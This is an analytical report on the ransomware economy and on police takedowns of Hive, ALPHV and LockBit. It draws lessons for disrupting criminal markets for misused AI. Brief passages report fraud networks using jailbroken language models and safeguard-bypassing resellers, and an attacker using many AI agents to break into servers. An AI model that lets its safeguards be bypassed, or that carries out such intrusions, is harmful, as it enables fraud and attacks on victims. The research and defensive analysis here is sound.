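# What Ransomware Takedowns Teach About Disrupting Markets for Misused AI

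## How does the ransomware business work, and what can authorities do to it?

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files, usually by encrypting them, so that criminals can demand money for the key. Most gangs now also copy the data and threaten to publish it. In their 2023 white paper, *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency (NCA) trace the business to 2013, when the gang behind a program called CryptoLocker combined strong encryption with payment in cryptocurrency. From about 2018 attackers turned to large organisations, which can pay more. In May 2021 they hit Ireland's health service and the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US east coast. *Showing the Receipts* (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024) reports estimates by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, that ransom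 payments were $220 million in 2019 and $1.1 billion in 2023.

Police, sanctions authorities and private companies have acted against ransomware gangs many times since 2021. The results they can achieve depend on how the criminals divide the work, and the people behind a single attack may never have met.

### One attack, from access to cash

Most attacks begin without a particular victim in mind, as criminals collect ways into computer networks in bulk. Some scan the internet for devices that lack security updates, while others spread "stealers", malware that copies the passwords saved in web browsers. Online markets sell those passwords, typically for under $100. An initial access broker buys many of them and tests them to find the ones that open a company's network. The broker then looks up the company's size in commercial databases and resells the best passwords for thousands of dollars.

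Aleksei Volkov, a Russian from St Petersburg, was such a broker. He sold access to several groups, including the Yanluowang ransomware gang, and took a share whenever a victim paid, according to the US Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies* (2026). He charged up to $1,000 for access on top of that share, and two of his victims paid about $1.5 million in total, according to ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks*. Because the access fee was so small, most of his income probably came from the ransoms.

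The broker's customer is often an affiliate, the attacker who does the break-in. He explores the network, largely with tools that legitimate administrators and security testers also use, copies whatever looks valuable and then encrypts the files. He seldom writes the ransomware himself, but rents it from an operator, a group that runs a ransomware brand as a service. The operator provides a web portal where he can generate a fresh copy with its own keys for each victim, a chat channel for bargaining, and a leak site, where the gang names victims and publishes the data of those who do not pay. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's assessment of cybercrime, adds that some operators also supply malware delivery, negotiators and laundering. Affiliates rent in large part because storing stolen data and keeping a leak site online takes a good deal of work and equipment.

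In 2023, three Americans who worked in cybersecurity, Ryan Goldberg, Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino, became affiliates of a ransomware operator called ALPHV or BlackCat. They agreed to give the operator 20% of any ransom, extorted about $1.2 million in Bitcoin from one victim, split the remaining 80% three ways and laundered it, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* (2026). Such terms were common. Cable and colleagues cite earlier blockchain studies that found the same 80/20 split at LockBit, and a 20% share in most of the split payments at a gang called Conti. In their own data, affiliates kept a larger share of larger ransoms. The NCSC and NCA say the operator's cut was about 45% "until recently", which is hard to reconcile with those payment records, though they also say that competition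 between operators has reduced it. Qilin, a leading ransomware brand in 2025, lets its affiliates keep 80 to 85%.

The victim finds a ransom note and usually calls in a firm that handles such incidents. If paying is an option, a professional negotiator talks to the attackers through the operator's portal, tries to lower the price and, once the victim agrees, buys the cryptocurrency and sends it. Martino, who held this job, sold victims' insurance limits and bargaining positions to BlackCat while negotiating for them, the US Department of Justice said when he pleaded guilty.

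If the talks fail, the attackers name the victim on their leak site and, after a delay, publish the stolen data. The threat of publication now puts more pressure on victims than the loss of their files. Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, in *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, cite their earlier finding that victims would pay 5.5 times as much when the attackers had also taken data, and Europol observes that companies now cope better with losing their files than with seeing them published. Because victims are named when talks fail, leak sites mainly list those who refused to pay, and attack counts based on these sites miss most of those who paid.

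Once the ransom arrives, the operator and affiliate each have to convert their share into money they can spend. They hide its origin by passing it through mixers, which blend many people's coins, or by moving it between blockchains, then sell it through an exchange with lax checks. The US Treasury sanctioned one such exchange, SUEX.

### Dependence and reputation

Affiliates can switch operators for a better share or better software, but an operator without affiliates earns nothing. Both rely on suppliers who sell to many gangs at once: access brokers, password markets, services that disguise malware from antivirus programs, and "bulletproof" hosting companies that ignore complaints. A few closed groups, such as Cl0p, write their own malware, run much of their own infrastructure and carry out the attacks themselves. Europol considers these groups more resilient, and harder to identify because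 they leave fewer traces in the records that police seize from criminal services.

Nobody in this trade can enforce a contract in court, so an operator depends on its reputation. Affiliates have to trust it to pay their share and protect their identities. Victims have little reason to pay unless they believe they will get a working key and their stolen data will stay private. The operator must protect its reputation while strangers carry out attacks under its name. When a LockBit affiliate attacked Britain's Royal Mail, LockBit denied responsibility until it had worked out which affiliate had done it.

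A gang with a damaged name can rebrand, which helps it hide from police. But Meurs and colleagues point out that victims may pay less to a brand with no history, which gives the gang a reason to let people know who is behind the new name. Gangs can also cheat their own affiliates. Owenson (2024) writes in *How Law Enforcement's Ransomware Strategies Are Evolving* that ALPHV appears to have shut itself down in 2024 after keeping a large sum it owed to one of its affiliates. Owenson, whose company investigates the dark web, sees the recent police operations as attacks on gangs' credibility as much as on their servers.

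### Five kinds of intervention

Authorities have five main ways to act against a gang, and private firms sometimes take part. The most familiar is arrest. In February 2021, French and Ukrainian police arrested affiliates of a gang called Egregor, and the gang stopped operating.

Sanctions freeze a named person's assets and restrict their travel. Britain imposed its first cyber sanctions in February 2023, together with the United States, on seven Russians it linked to Conti and to Trickbot, a related malware operation. Conti's leak site had gone quiet months earlier. *UK Sanctions Implementation and Strategy Taskforce*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, explains that the British government also uses sanctions to expose criminals' identities, make it harder for them to cash in and weaken other criminals' trust in them.

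Investigators can also freeze a ransom with the help of a cryptocurrency exchange. After one such freeze, Maastricht University got back more money than it had paid Cl0p because Bitcoin had risen in the meantime, but Cl0p kept operating.

Releasing decryption keys helps victims directly. In September 2021 the security company Bitdefender published a master key that unlocked the files of everyone the REvil gang had hit before 13 July that year.

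A takedown is the seizure or disabling of criminal infrastructure, by police or by a company with a court order. In February 2024, agencies from ten countries took over LockBit's leak site and administration system. SC Media's *Fears post-LockBit ransomware void won't last long* reports that they also froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts, obtained over 1,000 decryption keys and arrested two people. Because the operation combined four of the five methods, it is hard to tell which of them were effective.

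Timing also makes it hard to judge an intervention's effect, because a brand that disappears around the same date may already have been shutting down. The NCSC and NCA write that DarkSide, the brand behind the Colonial Pipeline attack, collapsed after law enforcement seized an affiliate's cryptocurrency. But Meurs and colleagues place the seizure after the gang had moved to a new name, and they could not establish whether police or the gang itself had taken its leak site offline.

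### From prosecution to disruption

Arrests are rare because most operators live where Western police cannot reach them. RUSI's *Organised Cybercrime* describes a concentration of operators in "permissive" jurisdictions, above all Russia. According to *Analysis of Counter-Ransomware Activities in 2024* (2025), on the security researcher BushidoToken's blog, Russian-speaking criminal forums have openly posted rules that let members operate freely as long as they spare Russia and the Commonwealth of Independent States, the group of former Soviet republics around it. The NCA thinks it highly likely that the Russian state usually does no more than tolerate the gangs. Some have closer ties to it, such as Evil Corp, an older gang whose leader is reportedly the son-in-law of a former officer of the FSB, Russia's security service.

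Russia has become a less dependable shelter. *Dark Covenant 3.0*, an October 2025 report by the security firm Recorded Future, describes a series of high-profile arrests by Russian authorities after a Western-led campaign began in May 2024. Before then, the authorities had almost never interfered. Distance also protects suspects only while they stay out of reach. Police caught Volkov in Rome, and the FBI tracked Goldberg through ten countries when he tried to flee.

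Besides the difficulty of geography, investigators often cannot pin an attack on one culprit because a broker, an affiliate and an operator are all involved. Hosting and internet companies may also have deleted their records by the time investigators ask for them. The NCA concluded that investigating a single attack "will rarely be productive in itself". Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, said that Britain was "not going to arrest our way out of this problem", according to The Record's *UK urged to get on forward foot with ransomware*.

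So police shifted their aim from convictions to disruption. The NCA counts an operation as a disruption if it leaves a criminal organisation unable to work at its usual level, whether or not anyone goes to prison. Jamie MacColl, a researcher at RUSI, calls this a "disruption- and harm reduction-based strategy". He argues that takedowns alone may push criminals to improve their security, while distrust among them does more lasting damage. The drawback of the new aim is that the people behind a disrupted gang are usually free to start again. Success also has to be measured by something other than convictions. Smeets, MacColl and colleagues propose four dimensions in *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*: how severe the damage is, how much of the criminal ecosystem it affects, how long it lasts and how easily the gang can reverse it, and what signal it sends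 to others.

### Effort, risk, reward and displacement

The theory behind this approach, situational crime prevention, is older than ransomware. It grew out of research at the British Home Office and holds that a crime requires an opportunity as well as an offender. Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, defines it as measures that target one highly specific form of crime by changing its immediate setting, so that the crime takes more effort, carries more risk, brings less reward or becomes harder to excuse. One of his cases is baggage screening, which reduced aircraft hijackings without changing hijackers' motives.

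Meurs and colleagues sort the five interventions by these levers. Arrests and sanctions raise the risk, freezing cryptocurrency and releasing free decryption keys reduce the reward, and a takedown raises the effort because the gang has to rebuild. Some interventions fit these categories only loosely. Clarke distinguished situational prevention from detecting and punishing offenders, so an arrest counts as situational prevention mainly because it frightens offenders who are still at large. Rebuilding after a takedown may take little effort if the gang kept backups. Of the 13 police officers, prosecutors and security specialists Meurs and colleagues interviewed, nine expected the loss of a leak site to have only a symbolic effect. One of the officers still thought it useful because it embarrasses an operator in front of its affiliates.

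Critics of situational prevention have long objected that it only displaces crime, which shifts to another group, service, place or method instead of stopping. Clarke's comparison of steering locks shows when to expect displacement. West Germany made the locks compulsory in every car on the road in the 1960s, and theft fell and stayed down. Britain fitted them only to new cars, so thieves turned to older ones and had years to learn how to defeat the locks.

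Across many kinds of crime, displacement is less common than the critics assumed. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations and found displacement in 26% of 574 observations and the reverse, a fall in crime beyond the intended target, in 27%. But these figures are weak evidence about ransomware. Clarke's explanation is that offenders switch when the alternative serves them about as well, and an affiliate who loses one operator can apply to another from home. Europol counted more than 120 active brands in 2025. Closing one therefore seems likely to push its affiliates to others, although those who move may have to earn trust again.

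Police therefore want to find a chokepoint, a part of a criminal supply chain that many offenders depend on and cannot quickly replace. The ransomware program itself is a poor candidate. One seller offered the source code of a strain called Dharma for $2,000, and the code of LockBit and Conti has leaked, so anyone can use it. Access brokers, bulletproof hosts and laundering services are more promising because they serve many gangs at once, but they are chokepoints only if those gangs cannot quickly find another supplier.

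People concerned with the misuse of AI look at ransomware because criminals get AI through a similar chain of specialists. Those who want it for fraud, hacking or fabricated sexual images need not build a model. They can use one that a company runs or has released for download, or pay a reseller who has bypassed its safeguards. Europol reports, from industry intelligence, that fraud networks frequently rely on publicly available language models that users have "jailbroken" to get around their restrictions, and it counts this reliance as a weakness. A fraud call centre that depends on somebody else's model is in much the same position as an affiliate who rents ransomware. The actions against ransomware since 2021 provide a partly measurable record of what affiliates do when they are cut off.

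## Has ransomware caused less harm since the takedowns began?

Ransomware gangs took in less money in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023, and a shrinking share of their victims seems to pay. But the gangs now claim more victims than ever, and the ransoms that analysts can trace are still nearly four times their 2019 level. Nobody has a complete record of attacks, payments or damage, so researchers rely on four partial measures: victims named on leak sites, payments traced on blockchains (the public ledgers of cryptocurrency transactions), payment rates among clients of incident-response firms, and reports to police.

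### Claimed victims

Several companies count the victims named on the leak sites. The count for 2025 was a record of nearly 8,000, according to Invezz's *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (2026). Estimates of the increase range from 44% in TRM Labs' *New Disruption Opportunities in the Evolving Ransomware Ecosystem* to 58% in GuidePoint Security (2026). Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026), which uses counts from the tracker eCrime.ch, gives 50%.

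The third quarter of 2026 set another record for claimed ransomware attacks. The research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*), GuidePoint counted 2,760 (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*), and the security company Check Point counted 2,830 (Davison, 2026, *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*). All three found an increase of between 21% and 32% on the previous quarter, which is much larger than the differences between their counts.

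But the trackers read the same websites, which criminals write. Victims had confirmed only 247 of the 2,627 attacks Comparitech counted. Many of the rest are probably real, since companies have reasons to keep quiet about attacks, but some are not. Arete, an incident-response firm, told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims or copied names from other gangs' sites.

Leak sites mainly name victims who refuse to pay, and gangs often remove those who do pay. So the lists grow when more victims refuse, even if the number of attacks stays the same.

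### Traced payments

According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, Chainalysis uses ransom notes, dark-web posts and information from incident-response firms to collect the cryptocurrency addresses that gangs give their victims. It then adds up what those addresses received. Each total leaves out addresses that nobody has reported, so it starts too low and rises for years as more are found. Chainalysis raised its figure for 2022 by 24%, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*.

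| Year | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 2024 | $813 million | $892 million |
| 2025 | $820 million | about $900 million expected |

Headlines usually compare the newest year's first estimate of ransom payments with the previous year's revised one, which exaggerates any fall. *More Ransomware Attacks but Less Ransom Payments in 2024* (Freed, 2025) reports a 35% drop for 2024 on that basis. The drop is 26% if both years' first estimates are compared, and 29% if the later ones are. So payments did fall substantially in 2024. The 8% fall that Chainalysis reported for 2025 is much weaker evidence of a decline. Comparing first estimates gives a rise of about 1%, and Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to approach or exceed $900 million, a figure that would also be a rise of about 1%.

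TRM Labs, a rival of Chainalysis, likewise found that payments were flat, at about $850 million in both years. It puts all money reaching ransomware wallets, including transfers between gangs, at $1.3 billion, so totals from different companies can be compared only if they count the same flows.

Nobody has yet published a total for ransom payments in 2026. Chainalysis released its last two annual figures in February, so a first estimate should appear early in 2027. The recent decline may not last, because payments also fell in 2022 and then reached a record in 2023.

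### Payment rates

Incident-response firms see both victims who pay and those who refuse. Coveware, a Veeam-owned company that negotiates with gangs for victims, supplies the longest quarterly series. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) gives quarterly payment rates that average about 30% in 2024 and 24% in 2025, with a record low of 19% in the second quarter of 2026. The rate rose slightly in the third quarter, but nearly 80% of cases still ended without a payment, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

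Veeam warns that these cases are not a representative sample. Coveware advises clients to plan on not paying, which probably lowers its payment rate. GuidePoint's cases lean toward payment because it mostly handles severe attacks, in which victims are more likely to consider paying. Its rate still fell from nine of 18 cases in the third quarter of 2025 to about six of 29 a year later. With so few cases, three victims deciding differently would move the rate by ten percentage points.

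The share of the consultancy S-RM's clients who paid ransoms rose from 14% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). Trent (2026), in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*, cites a finding by the telecoms company Verizon that 69% of victims refused to pay, which implies that at most 31% paid. The security company Proofpoint put the share who pay at 54% worldwide and 58% in Britain, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026). Levels from different firms cannot sensibly be compared, but each firm's rate can be compared over time, and S-RM's increase is an exception to a general decline.

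### Reports to police

Police records could in principle cover both victims who pay and victims who refuse, including firms too small to hire a specialist. In practice they miss attacks that victims keep secret, and secrecy is often what victims are paying for. After the Silent Ransom Group's internal chats leaked in 2026, Coveware noted that the chats revealed the identities of several victims who had paid to keep their incidents out of the public domain. That gang steals data without encrypting anything, so its victims may have no visible disruption to explain. A rise in reports can also mean either more attacks or a greater willingness to report them, for instance after a new law requires it.

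### Putting the measures together

The first three measures are connected by simple arithmetic:

total paid = number of victims × share who pay × average payment

In principle, any three of these quantities determine the fourth. The Chainalysis payment rate fell from 63.8% in 2024 to 28.8% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. If the number of victims rose by half, about a third fewer victims paid (1.5 × 28.8 ÷ 63.8 ≈ 0.68). Since the total fell by only 8%, the average payment must then have risen by a little over a third (0.92 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 1.35). If the 2025 total does reach $900 million, the implied rise is about half.

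The calculation's result for 2025, that gangs found fewer payers and charged them more, depends heavily on the payment rate. With Coveware's rate, which fell only from about 30% to 24%, the same formula gives about 19% more payers and an average payment about 23% lower.

The number of victims is also uncertain. Suppose that leak sites listed every victim who refused to pay and nobody who paid. On Chainalysis's rates, the share of victims who refused rose from 36% to 71%, which would nearly double the listings if the number of attacks stayed the same. Listings rose by only half, so attacks would have fallen by about a quarter. On Coveware's rates, the same reasoning gives a rise in attacks of about 38%. Real leak sites list some payers and some invented victims, so neither result is an estimate, but they show that a 50% increase in listings is compatible with more attacks or with fewer.

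The Chainalysis rate also looks odd beside the others. It fell by 35 percentage points in one year, while Coveware's fell by about six and S-RM's rose. Chainalysis says only that the 2025 rate was "potentially" an all-time low, and links it to claims rising while payments stayed flat. The rate therefore probably depends on the number of victims claimed on leak sites. If so, false claims lower it, and payments that Chainalysis identifies later will raise it.

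Direct evidence on the size of payments is inconclusive. Chainalysis found that the median payment rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025. A median can rise that far because many small payments have disappeared, even if large payments haven't grown. TRM Labs, however, saw payments shift towards smaller sums. Coveware's average payment has varied widely. It was about $377,000 in the third quarter of 2025, $1.88 million in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.03 million in the third. The peak came largely from a few law firms that paid the Silent Ransom Group.

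### Damage that ransoms leave out

Even a complete count of ransom payments would be a poor measure of harm. The 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production in several countries and cost an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), roughly three times the total ransoms Chainalysis traced that year. The casino company MGM Resorts refused to pay a ransom in 2023 and estimated its losses at more than $100 million.

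The problem is clearest with hospitals, because one that restores its systems from backups and pays no ransom adds nothing to the payment total, even if it had to postpone treatment for weeks. A breach at the kidney dialysis company DaVita in 2025 exposed the records of almost 2.7 million patients. Comparitech found that claimed attacks on healthcare rose by 39% between the second and third quarters of 2026, faster than attacks overall.

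Refusing to pay can also shift the harm to other people. After the state of Berlin publicly refused a demand for $2.3 million in 2026, the Rhysida gang published 5.7 terabytes of stolen data, including citizens' personal information. The refusal counts as a success in the payment statistics. That does not mean Berlin should have paid, since payment might not have protected anyone. MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid a gang called The Gentlemen to delete its data, and the gang later began listing MIP's clients on its leak site to extort them too.

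### Why fewer victims pay

Such experience is one explanation for the lower payment rates. According to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), many lawyers and incident responders recommended paying LockBit until 2024 because they assumed it had a financial interest in keeping its word. Then police seized LockBit's systems and found data that victims had paid it to delete. If this discovery made later victims more sceptical, the takedown also reduced payments to other gangs.

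Distrust can also grow without police action. Since 2021, Cl0p has repeatedly bought unknown flaws in widely used business software, stolen data from as many of the software's users as possible and tried to extort each of them. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in the first campaign, which affected more than 100 organisations and probably earned tens of millions of dollars. Returns have since declined. Lost infrastructure is unlikely to be the reason, because Cl0p stayed in business and kept its method. GuidePoint has not confirmed any payments from Cl0p's latest campaign, in 2026, but attributes this to the stolen data, mostly engineering files, which put less regulatory pressure on victims than customer records would.

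Better backups are the most obvious alternative explanation. S-RM found that 69% of victims in 2025 could mostly restore their systems. But backups do not stop a gang from publishing stolen data, and 80% of the ransomware incidents S-RM handled involved confirmed theft. This may be why its clients paid more often that year even though most had usable backups.

Victims also have a legal reason to refuse to pay, since paying a person under sanctions can be an offence. The effect of insurance is harder to predict, because an insurer may require precautions that make payment unnecessary or may cover the ransom, which makes paying easier. GuidePoint says many of its clients are insured and that this can affect their decisions. Trent argues that insurance and professional recovery services have helped make extortion a durable business.

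Most of the companies that publish these figures credit several causes. Chainalysis lists better incident response, regulatory scrutiny and police action. Coveware called the 23% payment rate it recorded in the third quarter of 2025 a success for police, defenders and lawyers, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025) partly credited law enforcement for a 6% dip in listed victims in the second quarter of 2025. Two quarters later the count reached a record 2,416, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026).

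The explanations make different predictions. If backups were responsible, payment rates should have fallen mainly where gangs encrypted files. If distrust were responsible, they should have fallen mainly where gangs only stole data, and Coveware's rate for those cases did reach a record low of 15% in the second quarter of 2026. Sanctions should have lowered payment rates for sanctioned gangs relative to other gangs, starting when the sanctions began. To test all of these together, researchers would need records of individual cases, including the gang, the date, the state of the backups and the victim's insurance, but the firms that hold such records mostly publish averages.

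A rise in attacks would not prove that takedowns failed, either, because attacks might have risen further without them. Attackers have gained new tools in the same period. Hinton describes an attacker who used hundreds of AI agents against a brand of print-management server and broke into at least 11 organisations within 26 seconds of starting.

A takedown should have a more sudden effect than a gradual change such as better backups, and the months after the LockBit operation of February 2024 are the best place to look for one. Coveware's figure for the share of victims who paid rose from 28% in the quarter of the operation to 36% in the next, and fell below 28% only at the end of the year. Chainalysis traced $492 million in payments in the first half of 2024 and $321 million in the second. Some of that gap may reflect payments it had not yet identified, but even if all of the $79 million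 it later added to the year belonged to the second half, payments would still have dropped by 19%. Coveware's payment rate fell by only about 11% between the two halves, so the gangs probably also found fewer victims or collected less from each. One would expect this if the brands that had disappeared, including LockBit and ALPHV, were those best able to extract large ransoms, though ALPHV appears to have closed itself.

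## What did the operations against Hive, ALPHV and LockBit achieve?

Between January 2023 and February 2024, police announced that they had broken into the systems of three major ransomware gangs. The Hive brand disappeared at once. ALPHV kept operating for three more months and then closed, apparently after stealing from one of its own affiliates. LockBit shrank, came back and shrank again. In each case, investigators had spent months inside the gang's systems and collected decryption keys for its victims. The cases differed in how investigators used that access once they went public and how the gang's leaders responded.

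### Hive

Starting in June 2021, Hive attacked more than 1,500 victims, and it took more than $100 million in its first year, according to *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks on the Disruption of Hive*. One victim, a hospital in the Midwest, could not accept new patients during a Covid-19 surge and recovered its data only by paying a ransom.

FBI agents from Tampa got into Hive's network in July 2022. The Record's *We hacked the hackers* reports that they reached the gang's own control panel, so they could see who was under attack, copy the decryption keys and pass them to the victims without Hive noticing. The keys saved a Texas school district from paying a $5 million ransom, a Louisiana hospital from paying $3 million and a food services company from paying $10 million.

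The FBI had to leave Hive running to keep collecting decryption keys for victims. Affiliates were still attacking new victims in Florida about two weeks before the operation became public. A key also can't undo the theft of data or give a school or hospital back the days it has already lost.

The FBI gave decryption keys to more than 300 Hive victims who were under attack and to over 1,000 earlier ones, according to Industrial Cyber's *DOJ ‘disrupts’ Hive ransomware group*. The keys helped the first group far more, since most of the earlier victims had presumably paid, rebuilt their systems or given up on the files. Garland said the keys helped to prevent about $130 million in ransom payments, which is probably too high. Over roughly seven months, that is $18.6 million a month, more than twice the roughly $8.3 million a month that Hive collected in its first year. The $130 million makes more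 sense as the total Hive demanded, and many victims would have refused to pay or negotiated a lower ransom.

In January 2023 the FBI seized two servers in Los Angeles that held Hive's central records and, with German and Dutch police, took over its dark-web sites. Attorney General Merrick Garland announced no arrests. Hive has not returned under that name, but its members were free to work under another. *Unveiling the Fallout*, by the security company Trend Micro, reports that a year later criminals on forums the company monitored were citing Hive as a gang that had rebranded and come back. Both the forum talk and the disappearance of Hive's name are weak evidence of whether its members kept working.

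### ALPHV and Change Healthcare

ALPHV was the second-largest ransomware brand in 2023, with 12% of the victims named on leak sites against LockBit's 25%, according to a count by the security firm Secureworks cited in Computer Weekly's *A landscape forever altered?* (2025). The FBI got into the gang's systems through an affiliate whom the operator had interviewed and given a login, according to NetSec.news. Agents watched the gang for months, copied decryption keys and obtained 946 pairs of the cryptographic keys that control the gang's sites on Tor, a network that hides where a website is hosted.

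Those key pairs let the FBI take over ALPHV's web addresses but not keep them. Anyone who holds the private key to a Tor address can run a site there, and the network sends visitors to whichever site was announced most recently. Sophos' *Law Enforcement Takes Action Against ALPHV/BlackCat Ransomware* explains that the gang still had copies of the keys. Its sites went offline on 7 December 2023. The main one returned on 11 December and sent visitors to a new address, where the gang named a new victim two days later. On 19 December the FBI put a seizure notice on the old address, and within hours ALPHV replaced it with a message that the site was "unseized".

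In the ALPHV operation, the FBI's decryption tool did more good than the seizure. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Disrupts Prolific ALPHV/Blackcat Ransomware Variant*, the FBI could offer the tool to more than 500 victims and had already used it with dozens, saving them from ransom demands totaling about $68 million.

ALPHV's immediate problem was keeping its affiliates. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that ALPHV raised their share of each ransom to 90%, from the usual 60–80%, and promised to run their accounts from separate data centres. Rivals were already trying to recruit them. Secureworks researchers saw several operators offer to publish data that ALPHV affiliates had stolen, and one affiliate moved his stolen data to the INC gang's leak site. LockBit also advertised for ALPHV's affiliates. Trend Micro found that 20 affiliates registered with LockBit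 in December 2023, about twice the monthly average of the previous year and a half.

Even so, the operation did not slow ALPHV for long. The gang had listed over 20 victims on its new site by 16 January 2024, according to Arete. By late February it had listed nearly 70 since mid-December, according to *#StopRansomware* (2023), an FBI, CISA and HHS advisory updated that month. That is about 28 a month, the same as ALPHV's average over its first two years, when it listed nearly 700. ALPHV may have been more active than that just before the operation, but by this measure it had recovered within weeks.

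On 12 February 2024 an attacker used stolen credentials to enter Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that handles claims and payments between American pharmacies, doctors and insurers. The remote-access portal did not require multi-factor authentication. UnitedHealth's chief executive said in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024) that the attacker copied data for nine days and then released ALPHV's ransomware. UnitedHealth disconnected Change's data centres to stop the attack from spreading, which also cut off the pharmacies and clinics that relied on them.

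The damage far exceeded any ransom. Most pharmacies could process claims again by 7 March, but at the end of April Change was handling only about 86% of its usual payments, and UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion to keep healthcare providers solvent. The attack cost UnitedHealth $3.09 billion in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare ups data breach estimate to 190 million people*. By the final count, the attackers took the data of about 192.7 million people, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million*. Physician practices were still dealing with financial and legal consequences in June 2026, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Change Healthcare cyberattack and outage* (2024).

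Witty decided to pay. On 1 March a cryptocurrency address that researchers had linked to ALPHV received about $22 million. Two days later an affiliate calling himself Notchy complained on a Russian-language forum that ALPHV had kept all the money and suspended his account, and that he still had four terabytes of Change's data. On 5 March ALPHV announced that it was closing, blamed "the feds" and put up a seizure notice. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that the notice seemed to be a copy of the FBI's from December. Fabian Wosar, a ransomware researcher at the security firm Emsisoft, concluded that the operators were stealing from their affiliates as they shut down.

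Such thefts are uncommon among Russian ransomware groups, one security researcher said in Dark Reading's *BlackCat Goes Dark Again, Reportedly Rips Off Change Healthcare Ransom*. The December operation may have made this one more tempting. If Notchy was on the new 90% terms, ALPHV was entitled to $2.2 million of the $22 million ransom and gained $19.8 million by cheating him. It would have needed another $198 million in ransoms to earn that much from its 10% share. Under the old terms, which gave ALPHV 20%, it would have gained $17.6 million by cheating and needed $88 million in ransoms to earn the same amount honestly. By forcing ALPHV to pay more for its affiliates' loyalty, the FBI had more than doubled the ransoms it would need to match the gain from cheating. ALPHV's leaders also knew that the FBI had watched them for months, which gave them another reason to take the money and leave.

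The operation probably helped to end ALPHV, but indirectly, and only after the gang had carried out its most damaging attack.

### Attacks on hospitals

In its message of 19 December, ALPHV also told affiliates that it had dropped all its rules except the ban on attacking Russia and its neighbours, so they could now hit hospitals and nuclear power plants. SecurityWeek reported that the gang had previously vowed to leave hospitals alone. If the operation provoked the attacks that followed, the harm from them could easily exceed the $68 million in demands the operation averted.

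The best evidence for the charge comes from the US government. In their February 2024 update, the FBI and its partner agencies wrote that healthcare had been the most common sector among the nearly 70 victims listed since mid-December, "likely in response" to the administrator's post. An agency has little reason to exaggerate a harmful side effect of its own operation, which makes the admission more credible.

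But the agencies did not say how many of the 70 were in healthcare or what the share had been before, and healthcare could have been the largest of many sectors and still a small minority. Healthcare was also a target before the operation. The Justice Department listed it among the affected sectors on the day it announced the operation, and McKeon's *DOJ Disrupts BlackCat Ransomware Variant, Offers Decryption Key to Victims* noted that ALPHV had claimed an attack in November on Henry Schein, a large healthcare distributor.

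Gangs did not always enforce such rules. After an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit apologised, gave the hospital a free decryptor and announced that it had expelled the attacker. But he stayed, built another 127 attacks and entered 50 negotiations, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. If ALPHV enforced its ban as loosely, lifting it changed less than the announcement suggests.

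The link between the lifted ban and the Change Healthcare attack is even weaker. Change is a payment processor, so a ban on attacking hospitals might not have protected it. The attacker used stolen credentials to enter a portal that lacked a basic safeguard, and any affiliate with those credentials would have found a lucrative target. The higher commission may have mattered more than the lifted ban, because it gave skilled affiliates a reason to stay with ALPHV when rivals were recruiting them.

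A fair test would compare how the share of healthcare victims among ALPHV's listings changed after 19 December with how it changed at other gangs over the same months. Without that test, it seems likely that the announcement moved some attacks towards hospitals for about ten weeks, but it is unproven that it caused the attack on Change. The gang could retaliate because the operation had left its leaders free, its software working and most of its affiliates undecided.

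### LockBit

Two weeks before ALPHV closed, police took over the sites of LockBit, the market leader. The sites stopped responding at about 8 p.m. London time on 19 February 2024 and came back an hour later with a notice from the NCA. By the next day the leak site again had its usual rows of countdown timers, but each timer now led to a police announcement, an indictment or a technical report on LockBit.

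Police called the seizure behind this display Operation Cronos. Besides the leak site, administration system, frozen accounts and decryption keys, the National Crime Agency (NCA) and its partners took the platform's source code, the servers behind LockBit's data-theft tool and 28 servers belonging to affiliates, according to the NCA's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group*.

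The police aimed much of what they published at people who had trusted LockBit. They showed victims that the gang still held data it had been paid to delete. The NCA later said that some victims had paid for decryptors that did not work and could get no help from LockBit. Affiliates who logged in found a message, addressed to them personally, that police controlled the system and might contact them. The NCA also published the list of affiliates' usernames.

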